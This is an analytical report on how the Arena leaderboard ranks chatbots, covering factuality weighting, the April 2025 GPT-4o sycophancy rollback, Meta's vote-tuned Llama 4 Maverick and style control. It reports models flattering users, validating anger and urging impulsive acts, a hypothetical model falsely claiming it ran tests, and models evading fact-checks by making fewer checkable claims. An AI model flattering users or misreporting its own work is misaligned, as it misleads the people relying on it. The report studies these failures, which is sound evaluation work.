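A model that never makes a checkable claim therefore can't lose a factual contest. It ties with truthful opponents and beats untruthful ones. Arena relies on the votes to rank such a model low, and the votes should do so. Based on Pasch's vote shares, a model that declined every request for lack of ability or information would lose about 85 points through the votes, even at three quarters of their usual weight.

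The rules matter more for a model that declines only when it doesn't know the answer. The table below adds the 25 percent weight to the earlier estimate of when guessing scores better than declining. It assumes that the rival's answer is true and that a wrong guess loses the factual contest completely.

| | Votes alone | With a 25% factuality weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of declining | 16% of a win | 12% of a win |
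| Cost of a wrong guess | 22% of a win | 29% of a win |
| Share of guesses that must be right for guessing to pay | 27% | 59% |

The estimate is rough, but the change is large. A model that is right in four guesses out of ten gains votes by guessing, but under the combined ranking it would do better to admit that it doesn't know. The combined ranking comes closer to rewarding honesty than anything else in Arena's design, because it penalizes false confidence even when no voter notices it.

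The same rules don't penalize vague answers. A reply that calls the bridge old and much admired makes no claim that a search could settle, so it ties with a detailed and accurate history. Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, tested whether models answer faithfully from a document they have been given. Its AI judges first disqualified answers that didn't properly address the request, then checked the rest for accuracy. Arena leaves that first step to voters, who plainly dislike refusals but may not notice when a smooth answer says little.

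### Why 25 percent

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says the default weight of 25 percent prevents a model that is careless with facts from ranking near the top, while users' preferences still count for most of the rating. To argue against a weight of 100 percent, Arena compares a very helpful answer with a lot of information, 90 percent of it true, to an answer with very little information, all of it true. Arena thinks people would prefer the second only when the stakes are extremely high.

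That is a reasonable view, but it is a judgment about what people should want from a chatbot, and neither the votes nor the fact-checks can confirm it. Someone writing a pub quiz and a parent asking about a child's rash would probably choose different weights. Jung and colleagues argue more generally that leaderboard rankings follow the priorities of their designers more than the goals of their users.

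The weight given to facts can decide which of two models ranks first. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points on votes and trails it by 80 on facts. The second model overtakes the first once facts get more than 20 percent of the weight. Arena's method would allow users to set their own weight, but its website doesn't offer this. Arena did publish a chart showing how each model's score changes as the weight goes from zero to 100 percent.

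The choice of temperature also affects how much factual accuracy counts. Doubling the temperature in the bridge example would cut A's factual win from 0.88 to 0.73 but leave the official weight at 25 percent. Because voters catch some errors themselves, accuracy influences the combined rating somewhat more than its official weight.

Even so, a stated weight is better than the hidden one in the ordinary ranking, because a reader who thinks 25 percent is too low at least knows in which direction to adjust the ranking.

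### What the fact-checks found

Arena had checked more than two million claims by the launch.

| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Battles | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims found true | 87% | 89% |

These figures imply about two false claims for every three text answers, and about one for every search answer. Models with web search were slightly more accurate per claim, but they made about twice as many claims per answer, so more false ones too. These figures don't show whether search makes a given model more accurate, because the two sets of questions differ. Arena automatically sends prompts that probably need the web to its search ranking.

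Accuracy varied a little by subject. Models did best in mathematics and worst on legal and government questions, with software, medicine and science in between.

Across models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between the score from votes and the score from facts, and it describes the two as "largely orthogonal". This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's place in the ordinary ranking is a poor guide to how often its claims are true, and it comes from the company that runs the ranking.

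The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than the measured one. If Arena had spread its text battles evenly over 400 models, each would have had about 500 factual contests, giving a margin of error of about 25 rating points either way, and noise of that size makes any correlation look weaker. Arena's rules also lower the correlation, because a refusal can't lose on facts but does badly with voters. A weak correlation across models is still compatible with voters noticing some errors, as they did in Jung and colleagues' mathematics battles. Accuracy may explain too little of the difference in votes between models to produce a stronger correlation.

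Most of the models that led on votes lost points as Arena raised the factuality weight. When two measures are only weakly related, the models that lead on one will usually be closer to average on the other. They should therefore lose points when the second measure counts for more, even if voters don't prefer false answers.

OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models gained or stayed level as the weight on factual accuracy rose, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models lost or stayed level. Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta and ERNIE 5.1 from the Chinese company Baidu fell sharply. Most open-source models also fell to some degree, though some from Mistral and Tencent did not. Nearly every developer's models had become more popular with voters over time, but Arena found that only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual.

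Arena found some companies' newer models less factual than their predecessors. The table lists three such cases with the models' places in Arena's default ranking of 22 November 2026, which counts only votes. If a model appears in more than one setting, the table gives its highest place.

| More factual, older model | Place by votes | Less factual, newer model | Place by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
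| Grok 4 | 160 | Grok 4.1 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 |

Voters preferred the newer model every time, and they may have been right, since it could be better at writing, reasoning or code. But the newer model was less accurate in each pair, so anyone who used the votes to pick the more accurate one would have chosen wrongly. These pairs are not typical of all releases, because they include only those in which accuracy fell. The most extreme case is Grok 4.1, which Arena writes "heavily regressed in factuality". The drop at Google and Anthropic seems to have been much smaller.

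Google's own tests gave the opposite result for Gemini. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages the results of four tests, each marked by AI judges. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35 percent fewer on a test of what models know without looking anything up. Google has an interest in that result, but it could be correct and consistent with Arena's. Tests with set questions measure what a model knows, while Arena measures the claims it makes in open conversation, where a model that knows more may also make riskier claims. If that explains the results, the newer Gemini is more knowledgeable but less careful, which is a difference in honesty more than in ability. The two sets of scores alone can't show whether this explanation is correct.

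### Factuality and honesty

Arena counts a claim as factual if credible sources on the internet support it. Honesty also depends on what the model could tell was true, how sure it sounded, and what it led the user to believe. A model can fail at either factuality or honesty without failing at the other.

A false claim isn't necessarily dishonest. One of Arena's examples of a checkable claim is that the current US president is 82 years old, which was last true in January 2025. A model whose training data ended that month could repeat it in good faith. A fully honest answer would add that the information might be out of date, but leaving that out isn't lying.

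True claims can also mislead by leaving something out, and Arena's checkers can't detect this because they look at each claim separately. The imagined admissions chatbot that learned to leave out the Pell Grant never has to say anything false. A model could describe a drug's benefits in five accurate sentences, omit its main danger, and still get a nearly perfect average.

Nor can they check what a model says about its own actions. Arena's help page gives the example of a model that says "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran nothing. No website could confirm or refute this, so it falls outside the factuality score. Yet it is a clearer case of dishonesty than most factual errors, because the model had the record of what it had done. (Arena's Alignment Index, which it launched in October 2026, counts claims of this kind separately for AI agents.)

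The formula also doesn't account for how confident an answer sounded, although Arena says the factual part of the ranking should capture the harm of "confident misstatements". A model that gives a wrong date and adds that it is only 60 percent sure might score no better than one that gives the same date without any caveat. The method calibrates the checkers' probabilities but not the chatbots'.

A low factuality rating is still a reason to suspect dishonesty, since a model that habitually makes things up will produce many false claims. But so will a model that has learned a lot of outdated or mistaken information and repeats it. Telling the two apart would require finding out what information the model could have drawn on when it answered, for instance by asking it the same question in several ways.

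### Mistakes by the checkers

The checkers can easily be wrong. Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, but the statement has been correct since 2022, when a new antenna added six metres to the tower. A search agent that relied on an older page would make the same mistake, and the model with the up-to-date figure would lose the contest.

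Even a small error rate matters when most claims are true. If the checkers caught every false claim but also rejected 3% of the true ones, about a fifth of the claims they counted as false would be true. These errors would hardly affect the ranking if they were equally common for all models, but they may be more common for some, such as models that know about recent changes.

Arena also calls its checking "very pedantic", so a model that tells a child sunlight takes eight minutes to reach the Earth might lose to one that says eight minutes and twenty seconds. Many users would prefer the first answer, and it is no less honest.

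More worryingly, AI checkers may favour models like themselves. Arena (2026) found that AI judges picking the better of two answers chose their own 70 percent more often than people chose those answers. The bias should be smaller when a checker compares one claim with web pages, because that depends less on taste than choosing between whole answers. But a checker and a chatbot from the same company may have learned the same falsehoods, and a checker may search less carefully for evidence against a claim it has learned as true.

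Using checkers from different companies helps with this. Google DeepMind's 2024 test averaged the verdicts of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In February 2026, Arena (2026) tested a button that let users check a chatbot's claims with several independent models and see where they disagreed. The July ranking also uses more than one checker for each claim. However, it reduces their verdicts to a single probability, so readers can't see which claims the checkers disagreed on.

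### Arena's customers

Every choice in the method helps some companies and hurts others. On the July results, a higher weight would favour OpenAI and xAI over Google and Anthropic, and penalising silence more heavily would favour models that say more. Arena makes these choices while selling evaluations to the companies it ranks. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a January 2026 press release, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories Arena works with.

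When LMArena began selling evaluations in September 2025, it promised to rank all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". The factuality results give some reason to believe that promise, because they were unflattering to Google, a named customer, and to most of the models at the top of Arena's own table. However, they favoured two other customers, and no choice of weight would have pleased everyone.

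Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the company publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so anyone can repeat the fit on that data. The factual results are harder for outsiders to check because they also depend on which claims Arena extracted and what its checkers found. For the launch, Arena provided a viewer showing a sample of claims. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the only other startup that ranked models by crowd votes closed in March 2026, so no rival crowd ranking weights facts and votes differently.

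Developers will probably respond to the ranking if enough people use it. Arena lets them test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, then gives them the results privately and shares the conversations. A developer that wanted a better factual score could train its model to check more of what it writes. It could also train the model to make fewer checkable claims, which would be easier, and under the ranking's rules only a difference in votes would separate the two approaches.

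For now the pressure is weak, because the combined ranking is optional. A visitor has to open the filters on the text or search ranking, choose "Corrections" and select "Factuality". No change to this appears in Arena's changelogs or announcements up to late November 2026. In July, Arena found OpenAI's newest models to be generally more factual, but the top fifteen models in the default text ranking of 22 November all came from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

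## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days, although people who tried it in tests had liked it. Flattery is a common form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests. It is a failure of honesty, and it can cause harm when someone acts on it. Fact-checking can't catch flattery, because a web search can't settle whether, for example, a business plan is brilliant.

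### From launch to withdrawal

The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

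OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

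Suppose, for illustration, that a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main reward signal, but two points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings make up 20 percent of the reward, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Training favours the higher-scoring answer, so a moderate change in the weighting can shift a model from candour to flattery.

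OpenAI's checks before launch did not detect the model's sycophancy. Results generally looked good on its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, but flattery mostly affects ordinary ones. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

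OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their results with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update's training had also rewarded good ratings. The tests were therefore likely to favour the new version whether or not it was better for users.

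The update had good test results, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

### Approval now and costs later

A thumbs-up, like an Arena vote, comes from the person who asked, usually before the answer has had any consequences. A man who asks whether he or his sister was right in a quarrel may approve of an answer that takes his side, even if it later keeps them from reconciling. Training on that approval can therefore reward the worse answer.

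Researchers had found signs of this well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic collected for helpfulness in 2022. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these labels with 71 percent accuracy. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, so their choices rewarded both honesty and sycophancy.

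Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake with two corrections, one that only stated the user was wrong and one that also explained why. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time.

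Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not look anything up, which made false claims harder to catch. But they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and so had no pride at stake, which means a real user who has just stated the misconception may be a worse judge.

The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The test is therefore a poor guide to how often people saw such answers in 2023, but a better guide to what might happen as models become more persuasive.

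Human votes are not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Training against the preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while using that model to select answers reduced others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models learned to act as assistants, and present in every version afterwards. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so votes may be only part of the cause.

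### How flattery affects judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured both how people rate sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either an answer that agreed with GPT-4o or one that agreed with the forum users.

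In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's actions as justified or unjustified. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's average ratings compared with the critical one.

| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
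| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

People therefore gave better ratings to the answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship. They also described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many did not recognize the flattery. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment that varied whether 801 participants thought a person or an AI had written the answer. Participants trusted the answer less if they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement just as much.

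This problem existed before OpenAI's April update. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and found that on average the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In Reddit disputes where forum members had blamed the user, the models took the user's side 51 percent of the time.

However, the experiments compared an answer that took the user's side with one that condemned the user, and included no neutral answer. Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. After three turns with each, 54.6 percent chose to continue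 with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

This choice resembles an Arena battle, and a vote at that point would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those who talked to a neutral one, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). A rating of the chatbot's answers would not have shown this small difference.

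### Too much flattery

People don't always reward more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, which already offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Others first talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

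*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found much the same pattern. Participants were more satisfied with an ordinary chatbot (4.41) than with an objective one (3.76), and the ordinary one also scored higher on average than two deliberately sycophantic versions. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as flattering as people like.

If so, OpenAI's update may have gone past that point for many users, even though its small test group approved. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which some users complained about ChatGPT's flattery. One wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Others defended the flattery as a kind of therapy. People who like a compliment the first time may also tire of it after a week, which would explain why OpenAI later blamed short-term feedback.

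Conlon and Schwardmann also question how much harm ordinary sycophancy does. They compared people who used a chatbot with people who made the same decisions alone, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite initial views 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it gave them useful information along with the flattery. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than if they had decided alone. Most of the decisions were economic, so the results may not apply to a quarrel with a sister, where a chatbot has few facts to supply and people have more reason to want its approval.

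### Sycophancy in Arena's votes

The GPT-4o case involved feedback from ChatGPT users, not a public ranking. ChatGPT users usually rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while Arena voters compare two answers and may notice that one is flattering and the other candid. OpenAI also changed several things at once and did not publish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Neither of its posts gives an Arena rating for the withdrawn model. But OpenAI's A/B tests also included side-by-side preferences, which are close to what Arena collects, so it is reasonable to ask whether Arena voters reward sycophancy too.

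Arena voters favour answers that agree with the user, but only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied 12,759 Arena battles in which the user made a claim, such as a statement of fact or a judgement of their own work. An AI grader, which matched people's labels about 92 percent of the time in tests, scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether it should have. The winner was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4 percent of battles and less agreeable in 19.8 percent. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable.

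Much of that agreement was justified, since users are often right. A better measure of sycophancy is how often an answer wins when it endorses something it should have challenged and the other answer does not. By Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures, the endorsing answer won about 55 percent of these battles. A model that gave such endorsements in an extra 10 percent of its battles, but was otherwise equal to its rivals, would gain about 4 rating points. The two answers may also have differed in other ways, so the agreement may not account for all of this small advantage.

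Voters were much harsher on the opposite mistake. When exactly one answer wrongly disputed a correct claim, it lost about 74 percent of the time. If a model can't tell whether a user is right, agreeing is therefore the better way to win votes, because wrongly agreeing doesn't reduce its votes on average, while wrongly objecting reduces them a lot.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of request. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer won than the less agreeable one.

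| Kind of battle | Advantage of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|
| All battles with a claim | +8.6 |
| Correct factual claim | +14.2 |
| Mistaken claim about morals or relationships | +23.4 |
| Contested claim, user unreceptive to disagreement | +18.8 |
| Mistaken claim, user receptive to disagreement | −3.5 |

Agreeable answers had their largest advantage in the table on mistaken claims about morals and relationships, the area in which Cheng and colleagues found that agreement distorted people's judgement. When voters were wrong but seemed willing to be told so, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The advantage of agreeable answers rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 points when a lot was.

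Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a different pattern in Community Alignment, a dataset whose paid annotators came from five countries. These annotators showed almost no overall preference for agreement, and on mistaken moral claims they slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. They judged different prompts and answers, so the difference may not come from the voters alone, but it suggests that asking people to choose between answers does not have to produce a preference for flattery.

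Flattery can also affect the votes through tone. In 2025 Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, had an AI model sort answers by tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. This is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because a cheerful answer can still disagree with the user and better models may be more cheerful. Tone was also a factor when Meta tuned a model for Arena votes, the same month as the GPT-4o update.

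### New release checks and newer models

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with honesty, reliability or personality even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to what expert testers notice. It planned to release some updates first to volunteers who agreed to give feedback. The company had also realized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

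OpenAI's newer models seem less sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. In one, a student whose college application is due in three days has built the essay around an unsupported statistic and asks whether this is the right approach. The table shows how often some of the models wrongly went along with the user.

| Model | User unreceptive to disagreement | User receptive to disagreement |
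|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| Grok 4 | 65.9% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o, although we can't tell from the test whether the new release checks were the reason. It is less clear whether the industry as a whole has improved. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time, which suggests that competition for users had not made the problem worse.

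A model doesn't need to be sycophantic to do well on Arena. Claude Opus 4.6, the least sycophantic of the 14 models, ranks far above Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most sycophantic. Opus 4.6 is also newer and more capable, so its higher rank doesn't show that voters dislike flattery. But it suggests that the few points a model can gain from sycophancy matter much less than other differences between models.

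Sycophancy may be worse in everyday use than in battles, because many chatbots now remember things about their users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, all 14 models became more sycophantic. GPT-4o's overall rate of sycophancy rose from about 28 to 46 percent, and GPT-5.2's from about 5 to 8 percent. A battle that starts from a bare prompt includes no such profile, so voters may see less sycophancy than regular users do.

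## A model tuned to win votes: Llama 4 Maverick

OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter people. Earlier in the same month, Meta had deliberately tuned a chatbot for human preference, entered it on Arena, and then released a different one. Arena changed its rules as a result, and researchers soon published a long critique of how developers were using the site.

### Two versions of Maverick

In its launch announcement for the Llama 4 models, Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for Maverick, which put it in second place, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* described as optimized for conversation. The downloadable Maverick was a different version. The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4* pointed out that many users found it behaved nothing like the one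 on Arena, even with Meta's recommended instructions.

On 8 April 2025 Arena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 battles. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized for human preference. Arena also promised to update its policies and to rank the released version. That version came 32nd, and Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it.

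The published battles suggest what voters liked. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control switched on, its rating was 1,307 and it came fifth. The 110-point drop exaggerates the effect, because the adjustment must have lowered its rivals' ratings too. If the model had lost 110 points relative to its rivals, it would have fallen much further than three places.

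### Better answers or better-looking ones

The experimental version may have ranked 30 places above the released one because voters like long, cheerful answers, or because it was more helpful. Standard tests offer a partial check. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave the released Maverick 49 points on an index of seven tests, which put it third in a chart of 16 models, one point behind GPT-4o. The released version therefore did far better on the tests than you would expect from its 32nd place with voters.

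Outsiders could not run the same tests on the experimental version because Meta had not released it. If the two versions had similar knowledge and reasoning, most of the 30-place gap between them came from how the experimental one presented its answers. This seems likely, since Meta had tuned it for conversation, but it may also have understood requests better or explained things more clearly.

Length and formatting account for only a few of those places, since the experimental version was still fifth after Arena adjusted for them. Tone may account for more. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended style control to cover emoji and tone. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in rank, while the plainer Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Emoji had little effect on votes once the regression included tone and length, so they were probably not why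 Maverick won, though they were the most conspicuous feature of its answers.

Some of the released version's disadvantage may have come from first impressions. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025, when users could continue a conversation with a new pair of models after each vote. About 70 percent of votes were the first in their session. Including later votes significantly raised the ratings of the released Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lowered those of all the Gemini models. Perhaps users prefer plain answers more once they are well into a task. But the Gemini models lost less when they followed another Gemini model's answer, so part of the effect comes from having to continue from the answer of a different model family.

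The votes could also miss a serious failure of helpfulness. In a test of questions about long stories, the released Maverick got 28.1 percent right when the text reached 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6 percent. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*), so voters could not have given either version of Maverick a text nearly that long.

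The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can gain many places in the ranking by tuning for votes, but weaker evidence that voters chose the less helpful answers. Separating the two requires an estimate of how much of a rating comes from presentation.

### How style control works

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out to do this in August 2024. They wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. They counted four features of every answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Then they added the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

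$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers on feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that feature sways voters. For length, the difference starts out as

$$z = \frac{n_A - n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of tokens. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the other answer has 20 and for very little when it has 500. The researchers also normalize the features so that they can compare the coefficients.

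The fit estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. The ranking uses only the strengths, so it predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

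Length had by far the largest effect. In the April 2025 regression, which also included tone and emoji, its coefficient was 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings and less for lists and bold text. One extra unit of length, on the normalized scale, therefore adds about 41 rating points. If a model beats a rival 60 percent of the time, it leads by about 70 points. If its answers are also one unit longer, style control would cut that lead to 29 points, and the model would win 54 percent of battles between answers with the same length and formatting.

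When Li and colleagues applied the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B came third. The changes matched many users' existing impressions of these models, and those impressions had partly motivated the study.

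Style control began as an option and had become the default by August 2025. That month Arena made an exception for its search ranking, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently. Visitors who keep the default settings now see rankings with style control applied. In April 2025, when it was still optional, switching it on moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth.

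The adjustment can also remove too much. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. The regression can't separate the effect of length from that of reasoning, so it may attribute to length some wins that came from the reasoning, and lower the score of a model that explains things well. The researchers wanted to separate the two with randomized trials, in which voters might see the same answer with and without its headings and lists.

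### What style control leaves in

Arena treats style as part of what people prefer. Li and colleagues argue that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and Arena has listed tone, formatting and emotional resonance alongside helpfulness. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps than in one long paragraph, so a user who votes for the steps is rewarding real help.

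Some requests are mainly about tone. In the 2025 data on tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65 percent of the time. Arena's researchers thought this was probably because people ask chatbots to "roast" them, and a half-hearted insult is a poor answer to that request. Removing the effect of tone from the rankings would penalize models that followed such requests.

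This defence is convincing when the voter can judge the benefit immediately, as with the recipe, but less so when good presentation makes an answer seem more accurate than it is.

Style control doesn't help with that problem, because it adjusts only for length and formatting. Suppose two answers have the same length and layout, but one is confident and wrong while the other is hesitant and right. All four style differences are zero, so if the voter picks the confident answer, the whole win counts towards that model's strength. The same is true of a win that comes from flattering the user. Wu and Aji found that a crowd preferred answers with serious errors to correct answers half as long. Style control would adjust for the difference in length there, but not for the errors.

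In 2025 Arena planned to add the adjustment for tone to all its categories, but as of November 2026 its default text ranking still adjusts only for length and formatting. A developer who wants votes therefore has less reason than before to make answers longer, but just as much reason to make them warmer or more confident.

Adding more features to the regression would not settle the matter, because someone still has to decide which features count as style. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible addition. Controlling for these words would remove much of the penalty voters impose on refusals, including refusals of harmless requests. Whether a refusal is style or substance depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure.

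### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Meta had tried other versions besides the experimental Maverick. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions anonymously on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on Arena's ranking for questions about images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of those models seemed to get too few battles.

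Arena answered the main charges in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions under an unstated policy | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed |
| Publishing only the best score | Raises a rating by 50 to 100 points in simulations | Raises it by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain then fades |
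| Two identical copies of a model | Scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them | The margins of error overlap |
| Battles | Google and OpenAI received about 40% of the data | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the user's experience |
| Training on Arena data | Raised a win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | The test used an AI judge and no human votes |

The two sides were partly arguing about different things on private testing. Arena's policy did cover unreleased models, but in its reply Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, so this can't have been clear before. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

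### Picking the best of 27

The dispute over the size of the advantage turns on what makes one version score higher than another. If a developer tests $N$ versions and keeps the one with the highest rating, then

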